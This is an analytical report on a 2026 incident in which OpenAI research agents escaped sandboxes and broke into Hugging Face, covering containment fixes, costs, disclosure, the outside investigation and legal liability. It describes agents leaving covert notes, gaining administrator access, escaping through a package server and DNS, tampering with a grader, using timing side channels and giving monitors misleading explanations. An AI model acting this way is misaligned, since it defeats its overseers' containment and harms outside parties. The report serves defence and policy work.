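Part of the difference was deliberate, because researchers sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. A model in development may also not have completed its safety and alignment training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, points out.

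OpenAI expected some trouble from its agents' network traffic. Its August technical report describes controls meant to keep agents away from forbidden destinations and to show which job had made each connection. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

Limits of this kind work reasonably well on a model that gives up when something blocks it. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI writes that its earlier models stopped at the limits of a sandbox and went back to the user. A newer model, already in use inside the company, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. It did this, for example, on a benchmark unrelated to hacking, where the task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards. It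 also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks.

A research environment may therefore hold a company's most capable models, on machines close to its code and passwords, before the company has finished training them how to behave. A model there can do serious harm before any customer uses it.

### Models that never leave the company

Some powerful models are never released to customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. If a company ties its main safety checks to release, a model like this can go without them and still write code and training data that later models depend on.

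On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, the sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

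Outsiders can't check anonymous accounts like these, or tell how many employees agree with them. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the matter, since it earns its money from models it releases. But the Hugging Face intrusion strongly supports Anthropic's reply. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, and only a small number of its staff used it.

Keeping a model internal means that strangers can't ask it to help with a crime, and that the company can in principle watch or stop every copy. But staff may give the model access that no customer could, such as to source code or the systems that train its successor. OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, in which it tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. Another option under consideration, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new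 models'*, is to offer the strongest models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That could reduce misuse by the public, but it wouldn't make the research environment safer.

### Logins and network barriers

As part of its repair in early July, OpenAI stopped giving new research jobs a shared login. Agents had used the login to leave each other notes in May and as a starting point for becoming administrators in June. If each job has its own login, with only the permissions it needs, agents in different jobs share less that they can exploit. Investigators can also see which job did what and revoke one login without interrupting the other jobs.

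This rule was not enough by itself. After the repair, agents built their new message board with requests that needed no login. The leftover key material that agents reused on 19 July was also readable without a login. A company that abolishes shared passwords therefore has to find anything that can be reached without a login. It can't control passwords that strangers leave on the public internet, such as the ones the agents used against Hugging Face.

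OpenAI now isolates high-risk jobs from the network at both the sandbox and the cluster of machines around it. It also tries to prevent agents from changing those barriers. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials had opened public entry points in OpenAI's cloud systems, which may have exposed a small part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet.

The two barriers give much more protection if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose agents in 3 million sandboxes a day each probe their barriers once, and each barrier fails one time in 1,000. That is far more probing than anyone has reported, but at that rate both barriers would fail in about 3 sandboxes a day if the failures were independent, compared with about 3,000 if the barriers always failed together.

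| Barriers | Expected escapes |
|---|---|
| One | 3,000 a day |
| Two, failing independently | 3 a day |
| Three, failing independently | About one a year |
| Three that all rely on one login service, which fails one time in 100,000 | About 30 a day |

In the last row, the login service is 100 times as reliable as any single barrier, yet its failures cause nearly all the escapes. Another barrier that relied on the same service would hardly help. Real agents also share what they learn, so once one finds a way through, the next attempt is much more likely to succeed. The table therefore underestimates the risk of escape through independent barriers, but it shows why OpenAI's new rules require controls that don't depend on each other.

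### How an approved service extends an agent's reach

Suppose a firewall lets a sandbox contact a package mirror and lets the mirror contact the internet. Both permissions are reasonable, and neither lets the sandbox contact the internet directly. But if an agent in the sandbox can make the mirror fetch any address, the two permissions together give the agent internet access. The firewall doesn't block this because it allows both connections. Security engineers call a program that can be tricked into misusing its own permissions a confused deputy.

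OpenAI's agents got out this way in July, and the one that escaped in September misused DNS, the name-lookup system, in much the same way. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and it failed to reach any search engines directly. It then found that the DNS service forwarded its queries to the internet, and used this to question a public chatbot.

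An engineer can look for such routes by listing everything a sandbox can contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. An agent might reach anything on the final list, although some steps would require a flaw or a careless setting. For high-risk jobs, OpenAI's rules now forbid indirect as well as direct internet access. The company has removed Artifactory, its old package server, from its research sandboxes. After the September incident, it also restricted name lookups to approved domains and record types, and enforced this in two independent places.

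A shared service can also carry something harmful from one sandbox to another. In July an agent got Artifactory to store the agent's program under a trusted program's name. Any sandbox that requested the trusted program could then have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any sandbox received or ran it.

Agents tend to start probing when something they need is missing, so removing a service can make their behaviour worse if nobody repairs the tasks that relied on it. Before security staff block a package server, researchers should find out which tasks need it and either supply the packages another way or withdraw those tasks.

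### Isolating code and testing the barriers

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code written by models to run inside small virtual machines instead of containers. On 19 July, agents escaped from a container by exploiting an already public flaw in the kernel it shared with its host, so updating the kernel promptly might have stopped them.

The rule also covers software that an agent could compromise through its output. OpenAI included this because even a program that only reads the output has to process whatever the model wrote. For example, some of the July agents tried to plant malicious code in the container of the grader that scored them.

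A virtual machine isn't a perfect barrier either. OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its own infrastructure, and gave them the source code and configuration details to make it a harder test of the infrastructure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents found ways to escape the virtual machines and to pass each other messages through tiny timing differences in a shared processor. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and now checks for agents that try to collaborate.

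OpenAI intends to test like this regularly because a secure system can become insecure without anyone making an obvious mistake. Several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, may together open a path that none would have opened alone. The tests can also turn up flaws in other people's software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found a serious one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the underlying error in February, but nobody knew it was a security problem, so they had not released a new version, and even a company that always installed the latest release would have been vulnerable.

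A test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system is secure, because the testers may have missed something. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several more flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

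OpenAI is also adding tripwires. A tripwire can be, for example, a fake password that no legitimate job needs. Any attempt to use it is suspicious, so it should produce few false alerts. It could also detect agents that get in through a flaw nobody has thought of, provided they find the password and don't recognise it as bait.

### Disconnecting the machines

All these barriers depend on software, and OpenAI's agents kept finding flaws in software. Physically disconnecting the machines would give a much stronger guarantee. If a cluster has no cable or wireless link to the outside, an agent can't get out by exploiting a flaw in a package server, even if the company doesn't know about the flaw.

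The objection is the burden on researchers. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) reports that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that research teams would practically have to work inside the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else those were. He was unsure that the security benefit would justify this burden if only one company did it. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X, after many people had asked why the company didn't just unplug its models, that training requires many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments.

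Neither of them gave figures, and the engineer has an obvious interest in explaining why the job is hard. But the description fits DeepSeek's platform, which has many kinds of task workspaces. Somebody would have to carry all the material for these tasks across the gap, and any missing file could make another task impossible.

As a compromise, OpenAI decided in October to train its frontier models without the live internet. They now train on what it calls an offline world of stored web pages, and in simulated web environments. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's system still has some outside connections because staff need them to operate and monitor experiments. These connections are much narrower than general internet access, but an agent could still look for a way to misuse them.

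It isn't yet clear how well a model trained on stored pages will perform on live ones. OpenAI says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget points out that the company has not described what they would be.

Adler's objection is strongest against disconnecting whole data centres and weaker against disconnecting only the hacking tests that run with safeguards off. These tests are among the most dangerous jobs, and staff could load most of the material beforehand because the targets are known in advance. The company would still need separate chips for the tests and people on site to run them, and would have to check everything that left the room for hidden code. Disconnecting the tests would make outsiders much safer, but agents that shared a server could still leave each other notes, so researchers would have to do more to make sure that each score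 measured only one agent's work.

### What the rules cost

Immediately after discovering the July intrusion, OpenAI paused all frontier models in its research clusters that could run code or use internet tools. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code and then reviewed each job separately, with further interruptions following.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | What happened next |
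|---|---|---|
| Late July | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | Some resumed under new controls |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The run was still on hold on 26 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed without live internet access |

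It isn't clear from The Straits Times' account whether the training that resumed on 1 October included the large run that had been on hold since August.

The intrusion was only one reason for the August delays. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first announced a pause in some work after assessing how dangerous Astra's hacking skills might be. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra or hacking had yet to meet the stricter standard. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said that month that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

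OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first. This partly addresses a concern that an Apollo Research staff member raised in 2025, that strict security would hurt safety research more than other research. Safety work was still delayed, but other work had to wait longer.

OpenAI has described the cost as great but has not given a figure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company used more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million. The real figure may be lower because a company can usually find other work for its chips, but this estimate also leaves out the engineers' time and any sales lost from a delayed product.

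OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, though it didn't say how many. On 30 November it said that its pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that a careful company doesn't fall behind. Adler's doubt about a company acting alone concerns the same problem, that one company bears the burden of the precaution while its rivals keep training.

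At least one rival, Anthropic, has also accepted a delay, postponing the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Business Today reports that the aim was to strengthen security. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, so it may have been a precaution.

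### What researchers and security staff have to learn

The trouble in May began with a spreadsheet task that depended on files the agent could not open. A researcher would have seen that the task was impossible if they had known which files the agent could open from its sandbox. A security engineer who understood how rewards affect an agent's behavior would have known that the agent might keep looking for another way to finish.

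Researchers need to know what their agents can reach, directly or indirectly, and which login the agents use, but they don't need to become network specialists. Before launching a job, a researcher can open the task's links from inside the sandbox and check whether an old log contains a password. CIOL reports that agent jobs at OpenAI now require safety cases, so researchers there also need to know what surrounds a run in order to argue that it is safe. The written safety case may also matter if lawyers ask who approved the job.

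Security staff need to know what a test permits and what earns a score. In a hacking test, attacking the assigned target is normal, but scanning the company's own network usually isn't. A break-in during training may have changed the model, so staff should also keep the transcripts and find out when agents first used the vulnerability.

Some decisions require knowledge of both security and research. Suppose a security engineer plants a fake password in a sandbox as a tripwire. An agent may spend an hour trying to use it and fail a task it would otherwise have solved, and the researcher may conclude that the model has got worse. If the engineer tells the researcher about the password, the researcher can exclude that attempt from the results and study why the agent tried to use it. Closing a security hole halfway through a training run causes a similar problem. Scores may fall because cheating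 has become harder, and a researcher who doesn't know about the repair could mistake the drop for a fault in the training.

Security staff can't inspect every change when thousands of researchers are modifying environments. It is more practical for them to supply ready-made sandboxes with strict default settings and review only the requests for exceptions. The defaults would still have to allow ordinary work, or nearly every job would need an exception.

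In *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, the security commentator Matthew Rosenquist (2026) argues that technical skill in AI is no substitute for experience and leadership in cybersecurity. The repeated escapes at OpenAI give his argument some support. But its security team competently repaired the package server in July, and the responsible leaders did not know how the agents had been behaving. More security experience might have led them to ask about this, but they would still have needed someone who understood the agents to explain the answer.

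The evidence that companies are creating jobs that combine AI research and security is weak. Anthropic's advertisement for a research post touches on security, and OpenAI's for a security engineer touches on AI research, but two advertisements can't show how common such jobs are, what they involve day to day, or where the people in them learn the second field. OpenAI's transfer of staff isn't much better evidence, because a researcher who moves to alignment may never have to configure a network. For now, it is safer to assume that most teams will need two specialists, one from each field, to work together.

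### When the responders' tools refuse

Incident responders increasingly use AI models to read logs and malicious code. In July, Hugging Face's responders asked hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, to analyse material from the attack, but the models refused. The responders instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

The refusals are understandable, because a defender who asks what a piece of attack code does may send exactly the same text as a criminal who wants to improve it. A provider whose filter checks only the text can't block the criminal without also blocking some defenders. In this case, OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters for the agents that carried out the attack, but the people cleaning up afterward were refused and had to find a model that would answer.

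An open-weight model also lets responders keep stolen passwords and private data on their own machines during an investigation, and no provider can suspend their account halfway through. Nor does the model have to come from a company whose own agents may be under suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to read the July transcripts, did come from such a company.

Criminals can download the same model, so its usefulness to defenders doesn't settle whether developers should release such models. Defenders also need suitable hardware and someone who knows how to run the model, and a small company may have neither in the middle of an attack.

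Hosted models could be more useful if providers verified defenders in advance and relaxed the filters for them. OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face in a programme of this kind, but only after the intrusion. Verification takes time. Providers would also still need to monitor how verified accounts were used, because an attacker who stole one could gain the same privileges.

The problem will matter more if OpenAI is right that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. A security team can prepare by testing its chosen model on old attack material before an emergency. If the model refuses, the team still has time to apply for trusted access or set up an open-weight model instead.

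## Disclosure, outside investigation and legal liability

In July 2026 OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of its package server software, about a flaw within about a day, but it did not tell the public until 5 August about the notes that agents had left on that server. Security staff have an established routine for reporting software flaws, but AI researchers have nothing comparable for reporting what a model has learned to do.

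### Two customs of disclosure

Someone who finds a security flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix, often about 90 days, because a public description of an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The maker then publishes the fix, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue so that users can check whether their version is affected. If an intruder has already exploited the flaw, custom also requires warning the victims.

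Machine learning's publishing habits come from academic research. Researchers publish papers, and companies publish model reports, often called system cards, that describe a new model's abilities and test results. Both decide what to include and when to publish. For most findings, a delay of a few months hurts nobody.

OpenAI and Hugging Face drew on both customs in the summer of 2026.

| Disclosure | Custom it followed |
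|---|---|
| Early July: OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog | Security |
| 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack | Security |
| 21 July: OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | Mixed: an incident notice that also discusses the models' hacking ability |
| Late July: OpenAI contacts the owners of other affected services | Security |
| 5 August: OpenAI describes the agents' notes at Black Hat | Mixed: a security conference, but no deadline for telling anyone |
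| 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report | Closer to machine learning: a long report, published when the company was ready |

OpenAI mostly followed the security custom for disclosing flaws in other people's software. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* noted that OpenAI's first statement named neither the vendor nor the flaw that had let the agents onto the internet. A week later OpenAI named the program, Artifactory, and said it had reported this flaw and several others to the vendor. OpenAI had also found that the agents behind the attack used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services, and was notifying the services' owners.

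Information about the agents' conduct came out more slowly. On 24 July, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report appeared 33 days later. OpenAI needed some of that time because its understanding was still changing, but no custom required it to send other developers a short warning in the meantime.

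### Could a learned behaviour have a flaw report?

A flaw report works because the flaw belongs to a particular version of a program, other people can reproduce it, and the maker can repair it for everyone. Learned behaviour doesn't fit this pattern well. Outsiders can't reproduce what OpenAI's internal research model did, because the company has restricted access to the model. There is also no patch to distribute. Another developer's model may have picked up the same habit from its own broken training tasks, and that developer couldn't tell from a version number that it should check.

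Researchers publish warnings, but nobody has a duty to act on them. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, Seldo points to the May paper, co-written by OpenAI staff, that introduced ExploitGym. In its tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, the pieces of data that prove a successful attack, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through vulnerabilities it hadn't been assigned. This was a good warning that agents would ignore the limits of a task, but a much weaker warning that they would break into another company.

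METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, also from May 2026, is the closest thing to a catalogue of such behaviour. The Decoder reports that it documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases escaping a sandbox or trying to hide what they had done. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of them.

A more useful warning would describe the conditions that produce a behaviour. OpenAI could have told other developers on 21 July that persistent agents given impossible tasks had used a shared server to leave each other messages. The UK AI Security Institute, whose agents went out of bounds a few days later, might have run its tests anyway, but it would have known to look for communication between runs. Such a warning would also reveal little about how OpenAI trains its models.

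Any reporting system would have to avoid separating cases by cause too early. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, but leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. That limit is reasonable for a study, but a real reporting system that adopted it would exclude cases where an agent followed an attacker's hidden instructions and include cases where an agent misbehaved without them. Investigators often can't tell the two apart on the first day.

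### An investigation on the company's terms

The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research gave the public its best view of the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days. They had agreed on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

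OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The day before, METR had published a list of questions for investigations of this kind. The agreement left out three topics from that list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The investigators therefore could not examine why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, although that day fell within the period.

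The outside investigators also depended on OpenAI for evidence. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the internal research model. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was likely to pick out the worst behaviour. After METR raised questions about the selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, a much fairer sample.

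OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings. Readers can allow for a missing question or a marked redaction, but they can't tell whether METR softened a sentence.

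### The case for an accident board

Some readers sharply criticized the arrangement in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong. One objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Another argued that the report wasn't independent at all, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to let the same investigators in next time. That reader praised the investigators but thought OpenAI was getting credit for independent scrutiny without accepting much of it.

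Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their argument. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined OpenAI's conduct had done so with its consent. The NTSB, by contrast, can compel evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. To protect developers, Arnold and Llerena propose that investigations begin only after a clearly defined trigger and cover only the incident, and that some confidential information receive legal protection.

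The NTSB also withholds some information. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* explains that the law forbids it to release cockpit recordings. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself what to withhold from METR's report. The NTSB usually lets the airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best. An AI board would need similar help from the developer, but it could demand the records if the developer refused.

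METR still had good reason to accept OpenAI's terms in July. No such board existed, and METR reached its agreement only nine days after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If METR had refused, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the agents' reasoning. The security firm CrowdStrike did some outside checking of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but as an adviser hired by OpenAI. Limited access is much better than none, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for an investigation the company can't control.

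For the most serious incidents, METR has called for independent researchers to lead or closely review the search for the root cause. They would interview staff, run the models involved and use automated tools to search the training data for earlier incidents. Ideally they would also run ablation tests, removing part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Such tests could help settle whether OpenAI's model learned to look for break-ins because it had been rewarded for earlier ones. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

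Government investigators can demand evidence. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena under the state's consumer protection laws, and that a group of 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. California followed with a formal investigation and a subpoena. In November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, had also issued a subpoena. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* adds that the Federal Trade Commission is examining the whole industry. These investigators are looking mainly for breaches of the law, so they may not need to find out how the model learned to behave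 as it did.

### Intent when nobody chose the target

Schneier asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and how the case differed from the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released this self-copying program in 1988, and it spread to university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not intended the crashes, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required intent only for the access, not for the damage.

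That reasoning helps explain why OpenAI's case is harder than Morris's. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff told agents to attack assigned targets inside a test. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company could be reckless if it ran a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks. They see a possible basis for prosecution in a CFAA offence that covers reckless damage. But that offence still requires the access itself to be intentional, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that deliberately launching the agents amounted to intending their break-in.

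Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 ruling that let a CFAA claim against Porsche proceed after one of its software updates caused unintended damage to a car. Like Morris, Porsche had chosen to send software to other people's machines. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, no court had decided how to judge intent in an intrusion carried out by an AI system.

A prosecutor might instead rely on wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers three situations: a user orders an agent to hack, a user gives vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, and an agent does something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Criminal intent is easiest to prove in the first and hardest in the last. However, disabled safeguards and ignored warnings can make a break-in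 look more foreseeable. OpenAI had turned off safeguards and received several warnings by 7 July, although the known warnings were about its own server and forbidden internet access, not an attack on another company.

Those warnings had reached different people. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England on the theory that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge, especially to prove intent. If a court combined it here, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that its security leaders had never heard about the message board.

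A ruling of 4 August complicates who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent acts for a user. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon's site for users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed because the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) notes that the result may depend on whether the user's device or the AI company's system contacts the outside server.

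In July, OpenAI was both the maker and the user of its agents, so it could not argue that a customer was responsible. The ruling could matter more when a paying customer gives an agent a harmless task and the agent hacks someone. The developer might then argue that the customer accessed the victim's computer, and the customer might answer that they never chose to access it.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access. A more serious offence covers reckless damage, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. The firm asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real damage. The question also concerns public bodies, since the UK AI Security Institute's agents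 took unauthorised actions against real people.

### What negligence adds, and who might pay

Under negligence law, a company can be liable if it failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm, even if it didn't intend to. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI removed safeguards, did not monitor the agents' reasoning, and restarted the test on a server that agents had misused before. OpenAI could answer that it had repaired every flaw it knew of and that the agents used a new one. The outcome would probably depend on whether a careful company would have expected agents to find another way out.

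Hugging Face would have to bring this claim under state law, because the CFAA does not allow civil suits for negligently designed software. Many American courts also refuse compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss, without injury or property damage. That could be a serious obstacle if the main losses were staff time and investigators' fees. Hugging Face has also publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, so it may never sue.

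Under a recent California law that Alston & Bird describe, a developer or user of AI generally can't escape civil liability solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

| Possible defendant | Argument for liability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It trained the agents, removed safeguards and controlled the network | Nobody there is known to have chosen the victim |
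| The researcher who launched the run | They may have known that some tasks were impossible or a server was unsafe | They intended only an authorised test, and employers usually pay for staff negligence |
| The outside evaluator | It supplied a test with an unintended internet connection | It may not have known, and the developer's model carried out the attack |

A careless researcher or evaluator couldn't easily be held criminally liable for helping someone else commit a crime, because that liability requires deliberate participation, as Just Security explains. In a civil case, a developer and an evaluator could both be found negligent. Their contract may determine how they split the cost, but it can't normally stop an outsider from suing either of them.

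The facts also differ between companies. Techdirt contrasts OpenAI's models, which broke out of a sandbox, with Anthropic's, whose prompts described a simulation. For a claim against Anthropic or its evaluator, Irregular, it matters more that neither of them knew the models had internet access. A court would then ask whether they should have checked.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies that plan to reduce any safeguard to first record the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision. OpenAI's new safety cases should create such a record. A careful record could help rebut a charge of recklessness, but one that mentions a danger and then dismisses it would support the charge. The attack on Hugging Face also raises the standard for other companies because, as Mishcon de Reya point out, the next company will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen a similar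 attack.

### What developers have to report

California already had an incident-reporting law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not apply. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the usual deadline as 15 days after discovery, with faster notice if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. An official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

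The threshold is high because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category was also a poor fit for the July agents, which were nearly always trying to fool an automated scorer. Lawmakers had deliberately narrowed the definition. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists one change that limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and another that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

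Klonick complains that most AI rules ignore models used only inside a company. SB 53 partly covers them by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The summaries are confidential, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so even a reportable incident would not automatically produce a warning to other developers.

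In August OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in its AI safety law, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, according to the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Other laws don't clearly fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it applies more clearly to models on the European market than to a research prototype. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law with a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it was not due to take effect until 2027. American data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, and in this case that organisation was the victim.

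The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the bill the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and the published draft still has blanks for the bill number and committee.

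The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical attack on Hugging Face apparently wouldn't trigger the bill's emergency powers. The reporting duty uses the same definition, so OpenAI might not have had to report the attack either.

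The text leaves some room for disagreement. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has reached another company's servers is no longer in one. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue the agents were taking a structured test throughout. The sponsors cited the attack as a reason for the bill, which suggests they want to cover such cases. However, the draft is dated 13 July, and Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had not yet disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably did not have it in mind.

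Outside testing, the bill may cover too much. It defines loss of control to include any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition could cover ordinary reward hacking during training, such as an agent copying a function it was supposed to write. A company might have to report thousands of harmless shortcuts but not a break-in that happened during a test.

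The exclusion could also deprive investigators of evidence. The bill requires a company to preserve model weights and records only after the government issues an emergency order, and the government can issue one only for a covered incident. OpenAI's repair on 6 July erased the agents' notes from the server, and the bill would not have prevented that.

Another proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), appears to handle testing better. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the act's four triggers, including loss of control of a model, require no harm. The act's exception for deception covers only tests designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception would not apply if an agent deceived its developer during that test.

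In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that sweeping reporting rules could collect useless information and that reports could lead to lawsuits. Lawmakers could partly address the risk of lawsuits by following the example of aviation, where American law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in suits for damages. To limit the number of reports, they could keep the exemption for tests but end it as soon as an agent reaches a system that its testers had not approved.
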